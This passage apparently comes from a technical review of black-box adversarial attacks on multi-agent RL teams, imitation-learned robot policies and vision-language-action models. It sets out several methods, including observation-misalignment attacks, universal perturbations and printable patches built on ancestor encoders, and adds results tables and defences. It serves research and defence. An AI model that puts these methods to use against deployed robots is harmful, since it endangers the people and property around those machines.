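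The learned constraint cannot explain the success by itself. When it replaced the true constraint in the max-cost attack, the ant's cost under the speed limit stayed near its normal level. The position task became slightly safer on average, though costs varied enormously between episodes. The paper describes the learned constraint as nearly matching the true one on the speed task, but the match is little evidence of its quality because the true constraint also had almost no effect there.

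To isolate the effect of transfer, one would keep the constraint and the dynamics model fixed and replace only the surrogate's gradient with the victim's. The difference in cost between the two versions would show how much the attack loses by relying on a surrogate. Comparing it with the four privileged rivals can't isolate this loss because they also pursue different objectives, as do those in Pan and colleagues' experiments. Max-cost relies on a critic's estimate of future cost, which was almost useless to the attacker on the ants, even with full access.

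### Disrupting a team through its observations

Andam and colleagues attack teams of cooperating agents. Their attacker never sees an action, so it cannot train an imitator. Instead, it uses the fact that agents working side by side see overlapping parts of the same scene, so one agent's observation helps to predict another's. Predicting the next frame, as the "psychic" proxy did in the snooping attacks, would also be possible without seeing actions.

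The attacker records the observations of all the agents and trains an "alignment network" f to predict each one from the rest. For agent i, with observation oᵢ and the other agents' observations written o₋ᵢ, the error is

Jᵢ = (f(o₋ᵢ) − oᵢ)².

During the attack, PGD changes the observations within the L∞ budget to maximize these errors. Suppose two robots must lift a box together, and each reads its position along a line. Robot 1 reads 5.0 and robot 2 reads 5.1. The network has learned that the readings normally agree, so the error is 0.1², or 0.01. With a budget of 0.2, the attack lowers the first reading to 4.8 and raises the second to 5.3, which increases the error to 0.25. Each reading is still plausible, but the two now imply different positions for the box.

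This calculation does not involve a policy. The attack harms the team only if its members need to agree on what they see and the numbers they now disagree on affect their actions. This is transfer in a loose sense, since a perturbation computed on one network damages others. But the alignment network models the relationship between the agents' views and does not approximate a victim's gradient.

A second attack uses no network or recordings. It gives the agents perturbations that are perpendicular to one another, so that their observations shift in unrelated directions. With three agents and four inputs each, the perturbations could be

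(ε, ε, ε, ε), (ε, −ε, ε, −ε) and (ε, ε, −ε, −ε).

The patterns come from Hadamard matrices, which consist only of +1 and −1 and have perpendicular rows, so any two patterns have a dot product of zero. No entry exceeds the budget. Andam and colleagues use a construction that produces patterns whose length is a power of two, and they leave the remaining inputs unchanged. For an agent with 15 inputs, the attack therefore alters only eight.

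### Results on 22 cooperative tasks

The experiments covered ten tasks in which three or four agents gather food on a grid, six in which four robots fetch shelves in a warehouse, and six battles from the video game StarCraft with 5 to 27 agents. Each agent's observation contained 15 to 351 numbers. The researchers trained victims with MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams. They also trained victims with QMIX, which extends Q-learning to teams, in the food and battle tasks. The attacker normally recorded 5,000 steps.

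One comparison attack used the victims' weights to make each agent's best action less likely. The other added random noise that was uniform, normal, exponential, or gradually drifting. Andam and colleagues reported whichever noise did the most damage at each budget. This makes the noise a demanding baseline, particularly since normal and exponential noise can exceed the learned attack's budget.

Most of the returns appear as curves, averaged over the middle half of 50 episodes. They differ between the three groups of tasks:

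| Tasks | Alignment attack | Perpendicular patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering food | Very damaging when agents see the whole grid, above all if they must collect food together | As good or better in the partly visible tasks that require everyone to cooperate |
| Warehouse | Effective throughout, and more useful as the robots see further | Slightly better when robots see only a 3 × 3 area |
| StarCraft battles | Consistently effective, including with 27 agents | Little or no better than noise in three of the six |

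The alignment network therefore helps most where the agents' views overlap. Where they barely overlap, there is little correlation to learn, and a fixed pattern can do as well. The StarCraft results are the best evidence that the learned correlations matter, because the alignment attack kept working in battles where the fixed patterns did not.

The attack needed little data. A network trained on 1,000 recorded steps did about as much damage as one trained on 100,000. A single FGSM step was nearly as effective as ten steps of PGD, and Inkawhich and colleagues had also gained little from extra attack steps. Rough knowledge of which readings usually occur together seems to be enough to make agents disagree. Recurrent networks, which use earlier observations, usually made the best alignment networks.

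Both attacks were weaker when they targeted only some of the agents, though the alignment attack generally remained effective when it reached at least half the team. The alignment attack chose the agents whose observations were easiest to predict from the other agents' observations. Andam and colleagues then used the network only to choose the agents and applied the perpendicular patterns to them. This lowered returns more than applying the patterns to randomly chosen agents, by an average of 11.5 percentage points in the food tasks and about 6 in the other two groups. The largest difference was 58 points, but in a few cases choosing agents at random worked slightly better.

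Andam and colleagues argue that a weak attacker is more likely to delay a team than to stop it, so they also measured how much longer the food tasks took:

| Food task | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole 8 × 8 grid visible | +6% | +76% | +286% |
| The same, all agents needed for each item | +11% | +189% | +227% |
| Two squares visible in each direction | +5% | +44% | +72% |
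| One square visible in each direction | +1% | +4% | +12% |

At the largest budget, the team in the first row took almost four times as long as usual. In the last row, the attack had little to exploit. The paper doesn't report the corresponding delays for random noise, so it is uncertain how much of the extra time comes from misalignment.

### What the attackers still need

Neither attacker sends the victim test inputs, but each still needs quite a lot:

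| | Demonstration-guided attack | Alignment attack | Perpendicular patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings | States and actions from 100 episodes | Observations of the whole team, from 1,000 steps or more | None |
| Environment or simulator | Needed to train the surrogate | Not needed | Not needed |
| Reading the sensors during the attack | The robot's current observation | Every agent's current observation | Not needed |
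| Altering the sensor data | Yes | Yes, for each agent attacked | Yes, for each agent attacked |

Andam and colleagues say that the attacker in their most restricted setting has no access whatsoever, meaning no information about the agents' behaviour. The attacker must still alter the agents' observations and know how many numbers each observation contains and their approximate scale. Control of the sensor data is the only requirement that all three attacks share with the 2018 generator.

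Some recordings are easier to obtain than others. Researchers sometimes publish demonstrations so that others can train safe robots, and the 2026 paper describes such releases as a source of risk. A team's live observations are less likely to be public, but an attacker that can alter them can usually read them too.

Other recent work presented as black-box assumes much more access. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, assume an attacker that records a team's observations and actions, trains imitations of the agents, and then interacts with the real team while it learns which agent to mislead and what to make it do. The attacker can also take over an agent's actions during training. It uses the imitations to compute the gradient for each perturbation.

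This comes close to the version of PA-AD that Sun and colleagues mentioned but did not test, in which a surrogate produces the perturbations. Chen and colleagues report that their attack performed best or nearly best in a comparison with four others across eight environments. They measured the team's reward and win rate, but not how often an agent took the chosen action.

### Defences and limits

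The first version of the 2026 paper recommended adversarial training and shielding, which blocks actions likely to break a safety rule. It also predicted that the attack would succeed less often if the agent's observed state included the safety constraint. In the revised version's tests, adversarial training gave inconsistent protection, as did contaminating the demonstrations to disrupt what the attacker learns from them.

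State-adversarial regularisation, which trains a policy to keep its actions steady when its observations change slightly, reduced the cost caused by the attack. A bound from Liu and colleagues, similar to the one Zhang and colleagues proved for lost return, may explain why. For a single altered observation, the bound on the added cost is proportional to the budget multiplied by how sharply the policy's action probabilities can change.

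Andam and colleagues leave defences to future work. They expect their attack to have trouble with teams that mix different kinds of agents or combine several types of sensor, because one agent's observation is then harder to predict from another's. A team's owner could train an alignment network and watch for a sudden rise in its error. The alignment attack would have trouble avoiding this monitor because it works by maximising that error.

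## Transfer between robot policies learned from demonstrations

Many of the networks that now control robot arms learned by imitation. In behaviour cloning, the simplest form, a network is trained on recorded camera images to match the actions a human operator took. This training uses no reward, so experiments on such policies bear on reinforcement-learning agents only by analogy. Some robot models go through a later round of reinforcement learning, which would make them closer to the agents in earlier sections, but the victims discussed here learned from demonstrations.

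Transfer should also be easier between cloned policies than between reinforcement-learning agents, because two cloned policies can learn from the same recordings. Failure to transfer between cloned policies is therefore stronger evidence that an attack won't fool an independent agent than success is evidence that it will.

### One perturbation for every camera image

Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, attacked policies from five imitation-learning methods:

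- Plain behaviour cloning outputs one action for the current image.
- LSTM-GMM adds a memory of earlier images and outputs a probability distribution that can favour several different actions.
- IBC (implicit behaviour cloning) scores many candidate actions and takes the best.
- Diffusion policy starts from random numbers and removes noise in steps until a short sequence of actions remains.
- VQ-BeT, a behaviour transformer, predicts codes that stand for short stretches of movement and then decodes them into actions.

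The attacker computes one perturbation δ in advance and adds it to every image for the whole task, like the reused perturbation in the TORCS driving tests. It starts from zero and repeats the update

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(Σ ∇L(s + δ, a))),

where the sum runs over recorded images s and the operator's actions a. L is the surrogate's own training loss, α is a step size, and clipping keeps every entry between −ε and ε. Suppose that brightening one pixel changes the loss at a rate of 0.5 in one image, −0.2 in another and 0.1 in a third. The sum is 0.4, so the attacker brightens the pixel in all three, although this slightly weakens the attack on the second.

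The budget ε was 0.0625, or 16 grey levels, on both the front and wrist cameras. That is nearly four times the average change Tretschk and colleagues' generator could make when it spread its main budget evenly.

The policies performed three simulated tasks: lifting a cube (Lift), moving a drinks can into a smaller bin (Can), and fitting a square nut over a rod (Square). When the attacker had the victim's weights, no policy succeeded more than 5% of the time on Can or Square. The attacks were less effective on Lift, where the diffusion policy still succeeded 47% of the time and IBC 69%.

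### Which pairs of policies transferred

For the transfer tests, Kalra and colleagues computed each perturbation on one policy and used it on others, including separately trained policies of the same type. The table gives the victims' success rates in percent, first on Can and then on Square:

| Perturbation made on | Behaviour cloning | LSTM-GMM | Diffusion policy | VQ-BeT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
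| Nothing (random noise) | 72 / 64 | 83 / 41 | 99 / 96 | 93 / 68 |
| Behaviour cloning | 2 / 7 | 48 / 4 | 31 / 93 | 91 / 47 |
| LSTM-GMM | 24 / 47 | 48 / 0 | 61 / 89 | 83 / 41 |
| IBC | 47 / 63 | 57 / 1 | 88 / 90 | 84 / 41 |
| Diffusion policy | 1 / 4 | 11 / 0 | 0 / 12 | 50 / 22 |
| VQ-BeT | 46 / 43 | 52 / 1 | 50 / 87 | 30 / 10 |

The table omits IBC as a victim because it almost never completed either task even without an attack.

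Transfer was far from symmetrical. Perturbations made on a diffusion policy made behaviour cloning and LSTM-GMM fail almost completely on both tasks, and did at least as much damage as perturbations made on another policy of the victim's own type. No perturbation made on another type of policy brought the diffusion policy's success rate below 87% on Square. On Can, only perturbations from a diffusion policy or another VQ-BeT policy seriously damaged VQ-BeT's performance.

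Skill at the task does not explain why the diffusion policy was such a good surrogate. VQ-BeT was just as good at Can, with a normal success rate of 97%, but its perturbations transferred much less well. Even IBC, which could not do Square at all, produced a perturbation that cut LSTM-GMM's success on that task to 1%. The loss used to attack a diffusion policy involves random noise. Averaging over that noise may make the perturbation less specific to one network, as using an ensemble of surrogates does, but the paper did not test this.

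On Lift, transfer mostly failed. An attack using the victim's weights cut the success rate of behaviour cloning to 7%, but a perturbation made on another cloned policy left it at 77%. Diffusion policy and VQ-BeT stayed at 97% or above whichever surrogate the attacker used. The exception was LSTM-GMM, whose success rate fell from 95% to between 11% and 34%. Kalra and colleagues base their headline figure of an 88% reduction on Lift on this result. But random noise alone cut LSTM-GMM's success rate to 41%, with wide variation between runs, which means much of the reduction was not due to transfer.

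All five methods use a ResNet-18 image encoder, which may help perturbations transfer. The encoders end up with different weights because each method trains the whole policy, from image to action. Kalra and colleagues leave open whether the transfer is due to the visual features, the architecture, the losses or the behaviour the task requires.

### Patches for vision-language-action models

Vision-language-action models are much larger. They take a camera image and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. In OpenVLA, a public model that many of these experiments use, an image encoder turns the image into a grid of feature vectors. A projector converts these vectors into inputs for a language model, which produces the action. To build such a system, developers usually start with a public model that already connects images with text and fine-tune it on robot recordings.

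Most attacks on these models use a patch that someone could print and place in the camera's view, as in the test on the toy robot. The patches in the transfer experiments below cover about 5% of the image and are plainly visible.

The early patches in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2024) required the victim model's weights. One of the paper's attacks, UADA, makes the robot's actions differ as much as possible from the correct ones. It succeeded every time in simulation and more than 43% of the time on a real robot.

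*Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs less access to the victim model. Its patch changes the image features as much as possible and disrupts their match with the instruction, so the attacker needs the weights of the victim's encoder but not the language model or any knowledge of the robot. The attack is "model-agnostic" in the sense that the same method works on different models, but it is black-box only if the victim uses a public encoder unchanged.

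Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, tested transfer to models the attacker had not seen. They made each patch on OpenVLA-7B and used it on OpenVLA-oft, a descendant with a different fine-tuning recipe, and on π0, which has a different architecture and training history. The victims worked through four groups of tasks in the simulator LIBERO:

| Victim | Success with no patch | Patch from a surrogate trained in simulation | Patch from a surrogate trained on real recordings |
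|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-oft, one model for all tasks | 98.25% | 5.75% | 40.25% |
| OpenVLA-oft, one model per group of tasks | 97% | 43.5% | 61.5% |
| π0 | 92% | 86% | 83.5% |

The "physical" label on the last column refers to the surrogate's training data; the victims in this comparison were simulated. The patches disabled the model most closely related to the surrogate but barely affected π0. The comparison did not include a random patch as a control, so even the small drop for π0 may be partly due to having something unfamiliar in view.

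Lu and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect transfer. Suppose that a linear map turns the surrogate's features into the victim's, with an error that changes by at most e when the attacker adds the patch. Then

size of victim's shift ≥ σ · (size of surrogate's shift) − e,

where σ is the smallest factor by which the map stretches any direction. If σ = 0.5 and e = 1, a shift of 10 in the surrogate guarantees a shift of at least 4 in the victim. If σ = 0.05, it guarantees nothing. In their measurements, a linear map explained about 65% of the variation in the victim's features, and the best-matched directions agreed almost perfectly. However, σ depends on the worst-matched direction. The measurements support the idea that the models share many features but do not show that the bound is useful, and a shift in features need not change the robot's action anyway.

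### A second arm in the picture

Another proposed cause of transfer is that every such model has to find the robot's arm in the image before it can plan a movement. *VLA-Hijack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) bases an adversarial patch on this idea. One part of the loss makes the features of the patched image differ from those of the clean image, with extra weight on the areas the encoder attends to most, which the paper takes to be mainly the arm. The other part makes the patch's own features resemble those of a robot arm, using words such as "claw" and the arm's features in clean images as references.

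They made the patch on one OpenVLA model and tested it on eleven others in LIBERO. These are average failure rates for each family of victims, calculated from the paper's results for individual models:

| Victims | No patch | Random noise | Picture of an arm | UADA, strongest version | VLA-Hijack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three other OpenVLA models | 28.7% | 33.5% | 44.7% | 96.2% | 99.9% |
| Four UniVLA models | 5.1% | 6.9% | 10.3% | 18.4% | 73.6% |
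| Four CronusVLA models | 8.3% | 9.6% | 10.0% | 12.7% | 21.1% |

The paper's overall average of 61.6% combines widely different results across target models. Patches made on OpenVLA nearly always worked on other OpenVLA models and often worked on UniVLA, where the policy's failure rate ranged from 25.2% to 100%, but they were weak against CronusVLA. Patches made on UniVLA likewise transferred well to OpenVLA and poorly to CronusVLA. Patches made from real-world recordings did about as well in the simulator as those made from simulated images.

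Independent evidence supports the idea that patches imitate robot arms. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) compared the encoder's features with and without a UADA patch, and found that the patch affected them much as a second robot in the scene would, although its loss was based only on actions. Lu and colleagues saw the same gripper-like shapes in UADA patches but interpreted them as overfitting that makes transfer worse.

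The CronusVLA results suggest that the arm explanation is incomplete. A CronusVLA model must also locate its arm, yet it usually kept working. An ordinary picture of an arm disrupted UniVLA and CronusVLA little more than noise did. The patch may transfer because the victim models encode arms in the same way, not just because they all need to find one. Both parts of the VLA-Hijack loss act on image features, so the attack would benefit from a similar encoder either way.

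### Testing the shared-encoder explanation

If fine-tuning leaves most of a public vision encoder intact, an attacker can download that encoder as a surrogate for the victim's, without obtaining a robot policy. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (Pang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests this with an attacker who has only a set of images with instructions and the vision-language model from which developers fine-tuned the victim. OpenVLA and UniVLA come from Prismatic-7B, and π0.5, the successor to π0, comes from PaliGemma-3B.

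The strongest version of the attack has two stages. It first distorts the features that the projector passes to the language model. Once these have moved far enough from their normal values, it also suppresses signs of the objects, properties and positions named in the instruction, which it looks for in a middle layer of the language model. These are the victims' average success rates in LIBERO:

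| Patch | OpenVLA | UniVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 93.1% | 96.6% |
| Random noise | 49.0% | 67.6% | 94.6% |
| Plain grey | 48.2% | 74.4% | 94.4% |
| Made on the victim's ancestor | 33.2% | 46.0% | 93.6% |

More than half of OpenVLA's drop in success rate came from having a patch in view, whatever its pattern. The pattern learned from the ancestor lowered the rate by a further 16 percentage points for OpenVLA and 22 for UniVLA, a clear effect but much smaller than the full drop from the unattacked rate. Pang and colleagues placed their patches at random, so a patch could cover an object the robot needed, whereas Lu and colleagues chose positions that avoided this.

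Pang and colleagues then attacked OpenVLA with patches made on other public models:

| Surrogate | What it has in common with OpenVLA | OpenVLA's success |
|---|---|---|
| Prismatic-7B | Direct ancestor | 33.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Same language backbone, different image encoder | 43.8% |
| PaliGemma-3B | Different language backbone, partly similar encoder | 48.7% |
| None (random noise) | Nothing | 49.0% |

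The gap between the first two rows is good evidence that the encoder matters, and Lu and colleagues' results support this. When they removed the part of their loss that shifts image features, OpenVLA-oft's success rate rose from 61.5% to 85.75%, whereas removing the part that redirects the language model's attention changed it by only one point. The strong transfer between OpenVLA and UniVLA in the VLA-Hijack tests is also consistent with this, since the two models have a common ancestor.

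These results don't isolate the effect of the encoder, because OpenVLA also got its projector from Prismatic, along with a language model already trained on that projector's output. LLaVA has neither. A similar encoder was not enough for transfer, since patches from PaliGemma, which uses a version of one of Prismatic's two encoders (SigLIP), did no more damage than noise. A cleaner test would train two victims on the same recordings with the same language model, giving one the surrogate's encoder and the other a separately pretrained encoder.

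π0.5 is the hardest case for the explanation. Its own public ancestor produced patches that barely worked, while UADA patches made on OpenVLA, which has a different ancestor, reduced its success to 87.7% or 82.9%, depending on the images used to make them. Pang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changed the features of π0.5 too much for its ancestor to be a good surrogate. They also suggest that its action generator, which removes noise from a planned movement in many steps, smooths the perturbation away.

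Smoothing is the less convincing of these reasons. Kalra and colleagues' diffusion policy also produces actions by removing noise, yet a perturbation made on a separately trained copy reduced its success on the Can task to zero. Objects in view can also disrupt π0, which generates actions in a similar way to π0.5. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) covered a sphere of 3 cm radius with an optimised texture and placed it in the workspace. It reduced the success rates of π0 and another model, RDT, by an average of 31.2% to 39.9% across 13 simulated tasks. They report that 81.4% to 82.2% of the effect carried over to a real two-armed robot.

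That attack, however, estimated gradients along random directions, as some query attacks on classifiers do, instead of using a surrogate. Each estimate took two runs of the task, so the 500 rounds for each task and model required at least 1,000 runs of every task on every victim. The real-robot results for the sphere and for UADA therefore show that an attack can still work when moved from simulation to a real camera, but they don't show whether it can transfer to an unseen policy.

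Changing the encoder during training may thus be a partial defence. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder on patched images to keep their features close to those of clean images. They report that this made OpenVLA more resistant to their own patch and to the earlier untargeted ones. Pang and colleagues point out that monitoring queries would not reveal an attack prepared on the ancestor. They suggest watching for sudden shifts in the image features instead, but did not test this.

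### Failure transfers more readily than control

All the transfer results above are measured by failed tasks, and precise tasks leave little room for error. On one group of tasks, Pang and colleagues measured how similar OpenVLA's actions were with and without a patch, on a scale where 1 means identical. The score was 0.52 for random noise and 0.48 for their patch. That small difference accompanied a drop in success from 66.2% to 39.0%. A small push in almost any direction can ruin a grasp, so these results give little evidence about whether an attack can steer the arm to a chosen place.

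The 2024 paper included a targeted attack, TMA, which trains a patch to force chosen movements. Fu and colleagues used TMA patches made on one OpenVLA model as a baseline and found that one version made three sibling models fail 52% to 84% of the time, while UniVLA models failed 8% to 33% of the time. These figures don't measure how often a victim made the movement the patch was trained to produce, so they are evidence only of disruption.

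*ADVEDM* (2025) comes closer to targeted transfer, but on still images rather than in robot control. It changes how a vision-language model perceives a chosen object while trying to leave the rest of the scene intact. The attacker computed perturbations on four public CLIP and SigLIP encoders and applied them to commercial models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. Success rates for the attack's two versions fell by about 20% and 30% compared with attacks that had partial access to the victim. A robot that overlooks a particular object may behave predictably for a moment, but the attacker would still need to plan a series of such errors.

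The phantom arm suggests a way to do this. If a model mistakes the patch for its gripper, and the patch lies 10 cm to the left of the real one, its planned movement should end 10 cm too far to the right. An attacker could then choose the error by moving the patch. Fu and colleagues expect a systematic deviation of this kind, but they report only failure rates for their transfer tests. Recording the direction of each victim's error for several patch positions would show whether an attacker can steer the arm this way or only make it fail.
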